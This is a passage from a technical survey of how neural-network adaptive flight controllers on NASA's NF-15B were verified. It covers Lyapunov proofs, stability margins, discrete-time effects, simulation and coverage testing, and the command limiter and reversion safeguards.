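The standard proof for a model-following controller is short when the aircraft has one state and the controller adapts one gain. Let $x$ be a motion such as the pitch rate, $u$ the control and $a$ an unknown constant that damage may have changed:

$$\dot x = ax + u$$

The dot means rate of change. The pilot's command $r$ goes into a reference model, which describes how the aircraft should respond, and the controller uses an adjustable gain $k$:

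$$\dot x_m = -x_m + r \qquad\qquad u = r - kx$$

If $k$ were equal to $k^* = a+1$, the aircraft would behave exactly like the model. Nobody knows $a$, so the controller has to learn the gain. Let $e = x - x_m$ be the tracking error and $\tilde k = k - k^*$ the error in the gain. Subtracting the model from the aircraft's equation gives

$$\dot e = -e - \tilde k x$$

The learning rule is $\dot k = \gamma e x$, where the learning gain $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Now choose

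$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{\tilde k^2}{2\gamma}$$

and calculate its rate of change:

$$\dot V = e(-e-\tilde k x) + \frac{\tilde k}{\gamma}\,\gamma e x = -e^2$$

The two terms containing the unknown $\tilde k$ cancel. Designers pick the learning rule precisely to get this cancellation.

Since $V$ never increases, neither error can grow without limit. Suppose $a=2$, so the ideal gain is 3, and the controller starts with $k=0$ and no tracking error. Then $V$ starts at $9/(2\gamma)$, and the tracking error cannot exceed $3/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 3 for a learning gain of 1 and 0.3 for a learning gain of 100. This gives designers a reason to choose a high gain.

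This proof fails the fifth property on Mackall's list because $\dot V$ is zero whenever the tracking error is zero, even if the gain is wrong. A reviewer who applied the list literally would reject it. Liu and colleagues cite LaSalle's invariance principle, a theorem that can establish convergence in such cases. For a constant command, it shows that the tracking error goes to zero, but not that the gain becomes correct. For example, with no pilot command, $x$ starting at 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the gain climbs from 0 to $2+\sqrt5$, about 4.24, and stays there.

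The proof above works for any constant $a$. If damage changes $a$ in flight, $V$ jumps to a new value and then starts falling again. Jacklin objects that a Lyapunov proof needs a mathematical description of the aircraft, so it can't show anything about stability once damage changes the aircraft. This is right for a controller with fixed gains, whose proof uses particular numbers, but too strong for the proof above. That proof still needs the form of the equation and the direction in which the control acts. If damage reversed the effect of $u$, the same learning rule would keep raising the gain and drive the aircraft further off.

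Jacklin's other objection, which holds without qualification, is that the Lyapunov proof does not establish how soon the error will become small. A controller that learns too slowly may not save a damaged aircraft.

### The Dynamic Cell Structure

*Lyapunov Stability Analysis of the Quantization Error for DCS Neural Networks* (Yerramalla, Cukic and Fuller, 2003) analyzes the first-generation IFCS network using a different error, the distance between the data and the cells that represent them. In his 2005 dissertation, Yerramalla proved that learning in the DCS, the sigma-pi network and the Adaline, a simple linear neuron, converges within a bounded time if the data do not vary.

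Fixed data help because every step brings a cell closer to the same point. If a single cell moves a tenth of the way towards that point at each step, its distance from the point shrinks by 10% and the square of the distance, which can serve as $V$, falls by 19%. After 22 steps, or about a second at 20 points a second, less than a tenth of the distance is left.

If just two data points, at 0 and 1, alternate and the same cell matches both, its centre never settles and ends up jumping between about 0.47 and 0.53. Proving that it converges to one position would require averaging over the data or shrinking the steps over time.

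When the data keep changing, the cell lags behind them. If the Mach number rises by 0.001 per step, a cell that covers a tenth of the remaining distance each time trails by about 0.01. The distance then stops shrinking even though the algorithm is working as designed. Yerramalla built his stability monitors for this situation, and *A validation approach for neural network-based online adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic, 2006) also pairs Lyapunov theory with online monitoring.

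Liu and colleagues planned to use the proofs to decide when to run a monitor. To save computing power, the software could leave it off in flight conditions that engineers had already judged safe. This is risky because a proof for unvarying data stops applying when damage occurs, which is when the monitor is most useful.

A Lyapunov proof that holds the network's data fixed also does not cover the feedback between the network and the aircraft. *Stability properties of neural networks* (Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic, 2006) states that a Lyapunov function can rigorously characterise the network's behaviour in every state for which the function is defined, and suggests combining it with probabilistic methods such as Schumann and Gupta's. This claim concerns how well a network fits its data. The DCS flew only open-loop. Had its corrections reached the controller, each change in the network would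 have changed the aircraft's motion, and therefore the data from which the network learned.

### Bounded error in the second-generation controller

The sigma-pi network did act on the controls, so its proof has to include the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe a controller that finds the control it needs by inverting a model with constant aerodynamic values for one flight condition. Simple reference models based on pilots' preferences set the desired response. The yaw controller was classical and had no reference model, so the proof above does not directly apply to it.

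Away from the chosen flight condition, or after damage, the inverted model is wrong, and the network has to learn the difference. As before, $\phi$ is the network's list of products, and $\tilde w$ is the error in its weights. Even the best weights leave some difference $\varepsilon$ that the products cannot represent. In the one-state case,

$$\dot e = -e - \tilde w^{\mathsf T}\phi + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot V = -e^2 + e\varepsilon$$

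If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds 0.02 in size, $V$ falls whenever the tracking error is larger than 0.02, but it may rise when the error is smaller. The proof no longer shows that the error goes to zero, only that a large error shrinks.

In *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* (2008), Nguyen and Boskovic made an argument of this type for a related controller that combined a network with a second algorithm for estimating the aircraft's properties. They concluded that the signals stay bounded. However, their inequality for $\dot V$ has no term that becomes more negative as the error in the network's weights grows, so it doesn't limit those weights.

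Suppose the one-gain controller starts with its gain $k$ at the ideal value of 3, the learning gain is 100, the pilot gives no command, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes on the aircraft. A small error always remains, so $k$ keeps growing, roughly with the cube root of time, and reaches about 24 after an hour. Although the tracking error shrinks throughout, if learning stopped after that hour, the longest delay in the control signal that the loop could tolerate would be 0.06 seconds, down from 0.38 at the start.

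The F-15's learning threshold guarded against this drift. With a threshold of 0.1 in the example, learning would never start, and the gain would stay at 3. A threshold at least as large as the biggest disturbance prevents $V$ from rising while the network learns. Nguyen's 2018 slides list two other defences, a damping term that pulls the weights back and preset limits on the weights. Both make the controller more robust but worse at following commands.

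The bounded-error argument depends on several assumptions about the aircraft:

| Assumption | What the proof needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known structure | The network's products can represent the missing effect with a small error | Damage introduces an effect that is not on the list of products |
| No unmodelled dynamics | A correction acts on the aircraft at once | Actuators lag, the airframe bends, and computers take time |
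| Bounded disturbance | The size of $\varepsilon$ has a limit | A limit exists, but nobody knows its value after damage |
| Continuous time | The weights change smoothly | The F-15 software updated them 80 times a second |
| Independent commands | The pilot's command does not depend on the error | Pilots react to what the aircraft does |

The last assumption failed during the IFCS flights of the mid-2000s. Nguyen cites pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop, on those flights.

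### Why a proof is not a margin

A proof of stability does not show how much extra delay or lag would make the controller unstable. For an ordinary controller, engineers use the gain margin and the phase margin to determine this. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where a signal has the same amplitude after one trip around the loop.

The one-gain controller becomes linear if $x$ stays at 1 while the errors are small. The equations are then $\dot e = -e-\tilde k$ and $\dot{\tilde k} = \gamma e$. In the notation of control engineering, a signal that goes once around this loop passes through

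$$\frac{\gamma}{s(s+1)}$$

where $1/s$ stands for the accumulation of error in the gain and $1/(s+1)$ for the error's natural decay. The Lyapunov proof holds for every positive $\gamma$.

Now suppose that the adaptive correction reaches the aircraft $\tau$ seconds late, while the rest of the control law acts without delay. The signal returns at its original size at the frequency $\omega$ for which

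$$\omega^2(\omega^2+1)=\gamma^2$$

At that frequency, the phase margin is $\arctan(1/\omega)$. A delay of $\tau$ uses up $\omega\tau$ of it, so the time-delay margin is

$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{\arctan(1/\omega)}{\omega}$$

The last column below repeats the limit $3/\sqrt\gamma$ from the earlier example.

| Learning gain | Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Phase margin | Time-delay margin (s) | Limit on tracking error |
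|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 51.8° | 1.15 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 18.0° | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.98 | 5.7° | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1.8° | 0.001 | 0.095 |

For high gains $\gamma$, the delay margin is close to $1/\gamma$. Raising the gain a hundredfold makes the proven error limit ten times smaller but removes more than 99% of the tolerance for delay. This loss does not appear in the proof because its equations contain no delay. At a gain of 100, the margin is shorter than one 0.0125-second cycle of the F-15's learning software.

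The margin also depends on what the aircraft is doing. When $x$ is held constant, the loop gain is $\gamma x^2$. With a learning gain of 10, the margin is 0.10 seconds at $x=1$ but only 0.011 seconds at $x=3$. The same controller is therefore closer to instability in a larger manoeuvre, and a margin measured only in quiet flight would overstate how much delay it can tolerate.

### NASA's adaptive margins

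The 2002 guide has testers check that gain and phase margins meet military specifications but doesn't explain how to measure them for a network that is still learning. Jacklin thought engineers might calculate them during steady periods of flight or in simulation, one point at a time.

Nguyen and his colleagues at Ames tried to calculate margins while the controller was adapting. Their bounded linear stability analysis uses the same step as the example above, where $x$ stayed at 1. It takes a short time window of length $T$ and replaces the changing inputs to the learning rule, $\beta$, with their average strength:

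$$\beta_0^2=\frac1T\int_{t_0-T}^{t_0}\beta^{\mathsf T}\beta\,dt$$

The adaptive controller then behaves approximately like a linear one, whose margins engineers can calculate in the usual way. They choose the highest learning gain $\Gamma$ that satisfies the specified margin and use it in the next window.

Nguyen and Boskovic tested the method on a simulated twin-engine aircraft that had lost 25% of its left wing. The pilot command was a pitch doublet. Over the first five seconds, the phase margin of the pitch loop fell steadily as the learning gain rose:

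| Learning gain | Phase margin | Meets the usual 45° requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1° | Yes |
| 100 | 53.3° | Yes |
| 1,000 | 24.6° | No |
| 10,000 | 8.12° | No |

The 45° phase requirement comes from a US military specification, MIL-F-9490, which also typically requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two. The highest gain that met the phase requirement was 212. With a gain of 10,000, the network by itself reduced the tracking error but added high-frequency oscillations. With a gain of 212, the oscillations disappeared, but the aircraft had large initial transients unless the second algorithm, which estimated the aircraft's properties, was also running.

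This improves on the Lyapunov proof because it gives a number that engineers can write into a requirement and test. The number is less reliable than an ordinary margin, though, because it applies to an approximate system and its derivation assumes that the second algorithm has already found the aircraft's true properties. That assumption is doubtful in the first seconds after the aircraft loses part of a wing. Even if the controller is stable within each window, it may not be stable from one window to the next.

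The margin depends on the product $\Gamma\beta_0^2$, so the permitted gain is inversely proportional to $\beta_0^2$, the strength of the inputs in the previous window. If every input doubled, the limit would fall from 212 to 53. Inputs are weak during quiet flight, so the rule permits a high gain, which the aircraft would still be using in the first window after damage or a sharp stick movement. Designers could cap the gain, but they would need another way to choose the cap.

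According to Nguyen, NASA researchers defined an initial set of metrics for adaptive control in a 2009 paper by Stepanyan, Krishnakumar, Nguyen and Van Eykeren. The metrics cover stability margin, transient performance, steady-state error and limits on control. In 2018, Nguyen wrote that they still needed validation in simulations and flight tests. He described the available techniques as fundamentally difficult to apply in practice, and the lack of mature tools for stability analysis as perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive systems. He also considered some predictions from Lyapunov theory too conservative to be useful.

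Other researchers changed the controller so that fast learning would reduce its stability margin less. *Verifiable Adaptive Control Solutions for Flight Control Applications*, a dissertation from Virginia Tech, develops a method called L1 adaptive control, which puts a low-pass filter between the learning and the control surfaces. The dissertation claims guaranteed limits on transients and a time-delay margin that stays above a fixed value no matter how fast the controller learns.

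In the simple case where the only unknown is a disturbance and learning is infinitely fast, a first-order filter of bandwidth $\omega_c$ reduces the loop to $\omega_c/s$, whose time-delay margin is $\pi/(2\omega_c)$. A filter of 10 radians per second gives a margin of 0.157 seconds, regardless of the learning gain. But the filter also keeps the controller from canceling disturbances that change much faster than $\omega_c$.

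### From equations to flight code

A flight computer does not solve the equations in a Lyapunov proof. It takes a measurement, does a calculation, issues a command and holds that command until the next cycle. Suppose that the one-gain controller runs 80 times a second with $x$ again near 1, and that each cycle uses the gain calculated in the previous one. With a cycle of $h$ seconds and $c=\exp(-h)$, the errors change from cycle $n$ to the next as follows:

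$$e_{n+1}=c\,e_n-(1-c)\,\tilde k_n \qquad\qquad \tilde k_{n+1}=\tilde k_n+h\gamma\,e_n$$

These errors decay only if $c+(1-c)h\gamma<1$, which simplifies to $\gamma<1/h=80$. A learning gain of 100 makes this program unstable, even though it satisfies the continuous-time proof.

If the program instead updated the gain first and used it in the same cycle, and the calculation took no time, the limit would be about 25,600. Both programs implement the same learning rule, and a reviewer who compared either with the equations could reasonably approve it. They differ in the order of two operations, and that order is not part of the proof.

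Rounding matters less here. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a change smaller than about 0.00000006 to a gain slightly above 1 leaves the gain the same. At 80 cycles a second and a learning rate of 1, learning would stop once the tracking error fell below about 0.000005, which is harmless. Learning could stop much earlier with coarser fixed-point numbers, so engineers need to check the effect of rounding on the actual processor.

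Hayakawa, Haddad and Hovakimyan, in *A New Characterization of Stable Neural Network Control for Discrete-Time Uncertain Systems*, develop a Lyapunov-based framework that treats a neural controller's discrete time steps explicitly and guarantees a form of asymptotic stability instead of just bounded error. This removes one of the assumptions in the table above. The others remain, including the one about unmodelled dynamics, which cause most unexpected delay.

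For DO-178B, the proof is most useful as evidence about the requirements. The guidance asks reviewers to confirm that algorithms are accurate, and a proof supports that for the learning rule. It also gives testers exact values. Nguyen and Boskovic use feedback on both the tracking error and its accumulated total, with gains $k_p$ and $k_i$. Their proof then fixes the signal that drives learning, up to a common scale, as

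$$\frac{1}{k_i}\int e\,dt+\frac{1}{k_p}\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{k_i}\Bigr)e$$

With $k_p=2$ and $k_i=1$, both coefficients are 1. A requirement can state these values, and a test can check that the code uses them. If an engineer later lowered $k_p$ to 0.5 without changing the coefficients, the learning code would still pass that test, but $V$ could rise and the proof would no longer hold. The record of the proof therefore has to list every gain the proof depends on, and the developer has to repeat the proof when any of them changes.

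Aircraft stability is mostly a question for system engineers. A Lyapunov proof can justify choosing a learning rule, and requirements-based testing can show that the code follows that rule. Evidence about timing, actuator lag and the pilot has to come from other sources. Under DO-178C's formal methods supplement, a proof counts only for the properties it covers.

Jacklin accepted that Lyapunov theory was mathematically sound but thought it highly possible that it would never provide the kind of assurance certification needs. He considered the most likely alternative to be high-fidelity simulation with nonlinear effects, real flight hardware and a moving cockpit for the pilot.

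## Simulation testing and coverage of neural flight controllers

The F-15 project also ended up relying on simulation. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, report that the team tried to establish stability with Lyapunov methods but got inconclusive results. Another 2009 paper, by Larson and colleagues including Burken, describes a Lyapunov proof that keeps the tracking error and the weights bounded. The two accounts are consistent if the proof covers only the design equations.

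### From the workstation to the aircraft

Mackall and colleagues describe four test environments, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before:

| Environment | What is real | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Batch simulation on a workstation | Nothing; software models the air, the engines and the flight processors | Numerical behaviour over many runs, including stability and whether learning settles |
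| Simulator with some flight hardware | Typically some flight processors, the data buses and a cockpit | Interfaces between parts, and handling as a pilot feels it |
| Simulator with the redundant flight control computers | The complete set of flight computers | Processor timing, every interface, and the effects of component failures |
| Aircraft | Almost everything, including actuators, sensors and wiring | Sensor noise, actuator behaviour and interactions with the structure |

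The aircraft in the last row can stay on the ground, connected to a simulation of its flight. Mackall and colleagues advise doing as much work as possible in the cheapest environment and testing thoroughly there before moving to the next.

The simplest simulations can miss the most important failures. Early design work often uses a linear model of the aircraft, but Jacklin and colleagues point out that such a model cannot represent a stuck rudder, which adds a constant push regardless of the aircraft's motion. Hardware simulators run in real time, which limits the number of tests. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion random tests without a failure, or about 1,900 years at 20 seconds each.

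Realistic hardware does not help if the simulator contains the same mistake as the network, as a simulator built from the square-nozzle data would have. According to Jacklin, DO-178B allows credit for high-fidelity simulation, but the applicant must prove that the fidelity is high enough, much as it must qualify its software tools.

### Does the flight code match the design?

The team built the controllers in Simulink, where engineers draw control systems as block diagrams, and a code generator turned the diagrams into C code. The developer of each model supplied a check case, which is a set of inputs with expected outputs. Larson and colleagues describe running it first in Simulink on the machine that would generate the code, then as C code on an ordinary workstation, and finally on the flight research computer, with a PC imitating the aircraft's data buses. A mismatch in the workstation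 run would point to the code generator, and one that appeared only on the flight computer would point to its processor or connections.

The flight computer's results never exactly match the model's, because the model uses 64-bit numbers and the data bus carries 16-bit ones. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, so an angle ranging from −180 to 180 degrees would arrive in steps of about 0.0055 degrees. The team accepted differences within a tolerance, but Larson and colleagues do not say how large it was. Choosing a tolerance is harder for a learning network, because small differences in the error signal accumulate in its weights and two correct versions can drift apart during a long run.

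Because the expected outputs came from the model itself, the check case could show that the flight code reproduced the design, but not that the design was good.

### The simulated failures

Formal testing took place on Dryden's F-15 simulator, which Gupta and colleagues had also used. The simulator calculated the aircraft's full motion and had a cockpit with a projected outside view. The tests covered the networks with and without failures, the data buses, the configuration files, structural loads, the paths through the program, and the effects of faults in the system itself. Pilots also flew the simulator to judge the handling and the jolt when the network disengaged.

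The flight control computers could imitate two kinds of damage. They could lock the left stabilator at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or at 2 or 4 degrees to either side, and they could multiply the canards' response to the angle of attack by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 leaves the canards unresponsive, and a negative factor moves them the wrong way. One cockpit menu offered five stabilator locks and eight canard factors, from −0.5 to 0.8. Burken and Larson give a canard range that extends down to −1.75, and Gupta and colleagues simulated factors as high as 2, which make the canards respond too strongly.

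A bent or missing surface changes the airframe's aerodynamics, and a jammed surface changes what the controls can do. According to Burken and Larson, both kinds of failure are common in accidents. None of the failures available for testing combined a locked stabilator with a canard failure, even though real damage could easily cause both.

The most precise pass criteria dealt with errors by the network. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the team assumed that its command could go "hard over" at any time, jumping to an extreme value and staying there. The pilots required that when the network disengaged, the aircraft's acceleration stay within 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically of its value in steady flight. No monitored part of the structure could exceed 80% of its design limit load, the largest load the designers expected it to carry. The loads model covered 40 locations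 on the airframe.

To check the loads, the team simulated full rolls, tightening 4 g turns and rolling reversals at 3 g. They inserted a hardover at one moment in the manoeuvre, ran it to the end, and repeated the run with the hardover half a second later, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. These runs tried only one in 40 of the software cycles in which a hardover could begin. If the scripted inputs were the same each time, the runs also had the same history up to the hardover, so they tested 40 moments along a single learning path.

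Larson and colleagues do not report the total number of runs. The cockpit menus offered 13 network settings and 13 failures. Testing every setting with each failure and with the undamaged aircraft, in three 20-second manoeuvres, would take 21,840 runs at a single speed and altitude.

If a simulated hardover pushed the loads above 80%, the team did not fly that test condition unless analysis suggested that the scripted stick movements had contributed to the high loads. In that case, the team repeated the simulation with recorded pilot inputs and flew the condition if the loads stayed within the limit. This was reasonable, because a script cannot ease off the stick as a pilot can. But the evidence for those conditions depends on the pilot in flight reacting much like the recorded pilot.

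These criteria do little to specify how well the network had to learn. Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they found that the network reduced the pitch overshoot after a reversed-canard failure. But even in the most severe case, it made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the pilot's next stick movements, so testing against a requirement based on later handling would have shown no benefit.

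### The defects that testing found

The team recorded each failed test in a discrepancy report and classified the failure as a required fix, a minor limitation or a problem they could work around by changing procedures. None of the failures required replacing the flight program. The team corrected some defects with new configuration files, which hold settings such as learning gains and weight limits, and then repeated selected tests. Fixing some other defects would have required a new program, but the team judged them minor and left them in place.

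Larson and colleagues do not report how many defects were found or in which test environment each one appeared, so readers cannot tell from their account how much each step contributed. The configuration files also complicate coverage. A new learning gain can greatly change the aircraft's behaviour without changing any code, so earlier coverage results would still look complete.

The team later checked the simulator by feeding it the stick and pedal movements recorded in flight during a manoeuvre in which the left stabilator locked at trim. The simulated motion matched the real motion very well, apart from the network's yaw command, which was very small. This supports the simulator's accuracy at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the condition Gupta and colleagues also used, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the flight envelope.

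### One test can cover all the code

Structural coverage works well for ordinary software because much of its behaviour depends on decisions written into the code. A network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Consider an invented network with two hidden neurons that takes in the Mach number $M$ and should return zero everywhere:

$$y=\tanh\bigl(200(M-0.92)\bigr)-\tanh\bigl(200(M-0.94)\bigr)$$

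The program multiplies, adds and applies the hyperbolic tangent, with no branches that depend on the input. Its only decisions are in the loops over the neurons and inputs, and each loop both continues and stops during a single run, so one test satisfies even the strictest coverage that Level A requires. If the program approximates the hyperbolic tangent in pieces, a few more tests will cover every piece.

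The network returns 0.0007 at Mach 0.9 and practically zero at Mach 1.0, but it returns 1.93 at Mach 0.93. A tester who tried only Mach 0.9 and Mach 1.0 would report complete coverage and no failures.

The F-15's pretrained network had some branches in the clamps on its inputs. The clamp on angle of attack depends on Mach number, altitude and the angle itself, and would need four tests if treated as a single decision. Those tests would check the hand-written rules but not the mapping that training produced.

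### The weights as a second space to cover

Testers of an online-learning network have to cover its learned state space as well as its inputs. For example, a sigma-pi network that starts with all its weights at zero outputs zero for every input until it learns. Tests run before then could cover all the code that calculates the output but would reveal nothing about the network's later commands.

The order of events also matters. Two tests can cover both outcomes of the F-15 software's decision whether to update a weight, but one second of flight contains 80 cycles, so there are up to $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) possible sequences of updating and not updating. Mackall and colleagues ask testers to exercise all the paths through the code, but say this is usually feasible only for individual units.

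Dividing each of the seven pitch weights into ten ranges gives 10 million combinations, a rough measure of the size of the problem. A 20-second run produces at most 1,600 sets of weights, so visiting every combination would take at least 6,250 runs, even if no combination were repeated. The real number would be far higher, because successive sets of weights are close together. The aircraft may be unable to reach many of the combinations, but nobody knows which ones. Wilkinson and colleagues later called for a measure of how well tests cover the learned states.

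### Choosing better tests

Mackall and colleagues' advice to check whole boundaries also applies to the pretrained network, because its clamp on angle of attack has a jump. Suppose the angle of attack is 18 degrees and testers try the four corners and four midpoints of the trained range of Mach number and altitude. In each test, the network receives either 18 or 14 degrees, whichever is correct for that point. A tester who moved along the lower edge, at 5,000 feet, would see the input jump at Mach 0.85, and one who moved up the edge at Mach 1.6 would see another jump at 25,000 feet. In a Dynamic Cell Structure network, the boundaries between cells also move as the network learns, so testers would have to repeat the check for different learned states.

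Mackall and colleagues also recommend testing between the training points. In the invented network, a test at Mach 0.95, halfway between the two original tests, returns 0.036, which is only 2% of the worst error and could easily pass. However, the slope there is about −14 per unit of Mach number, when it should be zero. These tests are therefore much stronger if testers also calculate the slope. For a network with few inputs, a grid error bound would remove the remaining doubt.

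Other tools search the test space automatically. Jacklin and colleagues describe the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool, which runs a Simulink model with every combination of chosen parameter values, or with random values, and scores each result against criteria set by the engineer. A genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the most promising cases, can also explore the parameter ranges. NASA Langley's RASCLE tool follows the direction in which the simulated aircraft loses stability fastest, so it may find a dangerous region in far fewer runs than random testing. But like any gradient-based search, it can stop at a moderately bad case and miss a worse one.

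Another Ames approach reduces the number of combinations, for example by covering every pair of parameter values. With ten parameters of five values each, a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair, while a full search would take nearly 10 million. The smaller set could miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, such as a certain speed, a certain kind of damage and a certain learned weight. The Ames researchers then used machine learning to group the results and identify the parameter ranges that lead to problems.

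He, Lee and Davies, in *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, consider conventional testing sufficient for simple systems that behave almost linearly and leave abnormal situations to the pilot. An online-learning controller meant for a damaged aircraft does not meet those conditions. In statistical emulation, engineers fit a fast statistical model to a limited number of simulation runs, then use it to predict the results of other runs and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They can then run the next simulations where the predictions are least certain. An emulator that assumes smooth behaviour could miss a narrow spike like the one at Mach 0.93.

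Testers can also set the learned state directly by loading chosen weights before the simulation starts. A sigma-pi network's output is linear in its weights, so for any given input the largest and smallest outputs occur where every weight is at one of its limits. With seven weights there are only $2^7=128$ such combinations. Testing them would bound the network's command for every permitted learned state at that input, though some of the combinations may never occur in flight. These tests would not show that the aircraft stays stable, because stability depends on how the weights, the aircraft and the pilot affect one another over time.

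Jacklin and colleagues mention a more exhaustive method, which rounds the continuous quantities to a small number of values so that a model checker can explore every resulting state. With coarse rounding, the checker can miss the state that causes a failure, but fine rounding brings back the original number of combinations.

### Coverage of neurons

Researchers testing deep networks later tried to measure coverage of the neurons instead of the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. They used it to help generate tests and found thousands of wrong answers in networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection.

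Finding errors while raising coverage does not show that high coverage means good testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, favoured particular answers and contained inputs that were less natural. They tested classifiers, so the result may not apply directly to a small network that calculates aerodynamic derivatives.

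But the invented network has the same weakness. With a threshold of zero, a single test at Mach 1.0 activates both neurons, giving complete neuron coverage, although the output is wrong by 1.93 at Mach 0.93. Stricter versions that divide each neuron's output into ranges would require more tests, and some of them would probably fall on the spike. For the F-15's sigma-pi network, neuron coverage would measure almost nothing, because the network has no hidden neurons and its behaviour changes through its weights.

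## Command limits and reversion on the NF-15B flights

Neither proofs nor tests could cover everything the sigma-pi network might learn, so the F-15 team limited what its output could do to the aircraft. Burken and Larson summarize the project's verification and validation approach as limiting the size of the inputs from the network's computer.

### The second-generation controller

In pitch and roll, the controller works in four steps:

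1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. A feedback compensator compares this with the measured rotation. It adds a correction based on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
3. The network adds a second correction.
4. An inverted model of the aerodynamics converts the total, which is an angular acceleration, into positions for the control surfaces.

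The team first used the same method in yaw, but the inverted model sets in advance how much yaw to mix with each roll. With a stabilator locked, this made the unwanted motion worse. According to Bomben and colleagues, the system reached acceptable flying qualities after a failure only once a classical yaw law replaced the inversion. A third network adds its correction to that law.

The F-15 network is simpler than its name suggests. Its designers dropped the multiplication of inputs by one another, which kept the number of weights small and sped up learning. Each correction is therefore a plain weighted sum, with seven inputs in pitch, six in roll and ten in yaw. The weights $W$ change according to the rule

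$$\dot W=-G\,\bigl(Z B_a+L\,|Z|\,W\bigr)$$

Here $B_a$ is the list of inputs, $Z$ is a learning signal that the software calculates from the tracking error, $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The team set the error thresholds for learning, called dead zones, at 120% of the errors they saw when they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft.

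One of the pitch inputs is the sum of the reference model's acceleration and the compensator's correction. The software kept the weight on this input between -0.5 and 0.5. At either limit, the network's correction is half as large as the command. Learning could therefore act like a large change in the controller's gain, which affects its stability.

### Separating the network from the flight controls

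The aircraft's flight control system had four redundant channels, each with three processors. In each channel, two processors ran the conventional control law and managed the redundancy, and the third ran the research control law. The network ran on its own computer outside the channels and sent its corrections over a data bus. The control laws were Class A software and the network was Class B, which Burken and Larson also call "Level A" and "Level B", using DO-178B's terms.

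Because of this separation, a crash of the network's computer could not stop the conventional control law. The limits on the network's commands also ran in the redundant computers, so a fault in the network could not disable them. However, the separation was incomplete because engineers loaded the files containing the limiter's thresholds through the network's computer. The flight computers relied on a checksum to detect corrupted values and locked out the research mode if it did not match.

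The weight limits and dead zones gave less protection against faults, because they were settings of the network software itself.

Separating the network from the flight computer also added delay. Burken, Hanson and colleagues put it at four to five cycles, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. For a motion at 3 radians per second, this delay causes 9 to 11 degrees of phase lag. The one-gain controller in the earlier stability example, with a learning gain of 100, could tolerate only 0.010 seconds of delay.

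### Why limits on the aircraft's motion were not enough

The first protection was to limit flight condition and motion. The pilot could choose between two sets of limits. The tighter set allowed vertical accelerations from −1 to 2.1 g and roll rates up to 75 degrees per second, while the wider set allowed −2 to 5 g and up to 300 degrees per second. Both kept the angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. If any value went outside its range, the system reverted to the conventional control law.

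Larson and colleagues tested these limits in simulation with hardovers of the network's command. When the command pitched the nose up, the system reverted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g, so a limit may trigger too late to stop the motion. A hardover in roll never triggered the limit on sideways acceleration.

### The floating limiter

The team therefore added a limiter that acts on the network's commands before they reach the control law. It has a window that follows each command, and it works as follows:

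1. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the network likes.
2. The window tries to centre itself on the command, but can move only at a set speed.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there, tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command stays at the edge until the timer runs out, the system reverts to the conventional control law.
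5. If the command passes a fixed outer limit, the system reverts at once.

Small, quick corrections can then pass freely, as can the large, slow ones that an aircraft with a locked stabilator needs to fly level. Larson and colleagues list these values for the later Gen 2a software:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Window size (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 |
| Fixed outer limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 |
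| Window speed before a failure (deg/s² per second) | 1 | 1 |
| Window speed for 3 seconds after the stabilator locks at trim | 150 | 50 |
| Window speed after that | 500 | 90 |
| Time at the edge before reversion (seconds) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Suppose that, before any failure, the pitch command is zero and the limiter's window extends 52 on either side of its centre. If a fault makes the command jump to 250, the control law receives about 52, and the system begins to revert a tenth of a second later. In simulation, the limiter reduced the peak acceleration after a hardover from 11 g to about 2.5 g with a canard failure, and from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g with a stabilator locked at trim. Without the limiter, the predicted loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit with the canard failure and 150% with the locked stabilator.

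The limiter can let slower faults through. Once the window is moving at its final speed of 90 deg/s² every second, a pitch command that grows by 80 deg/s² every second never reaches the window's edge. The command reaches the outer limit of 300 deg/s² in under four seconds, unless the limits on the aircraft's motion stop it first. The limiter also passes any oscillation that fits inside the window, because its designers assumed that a command that keeps changing direction does little harm.

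### Reversion, loads and the control room

The pilot could disengage the system in three ways, and the monitors could do it automatically. After an automatic trip, the flight computers faded from the research mode to the conventional one over one second. The pilots had set limits on the resulting jolt and checked it by deliberately disengaging during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals. Bomben and colleagues describe all of these jolts as benign.

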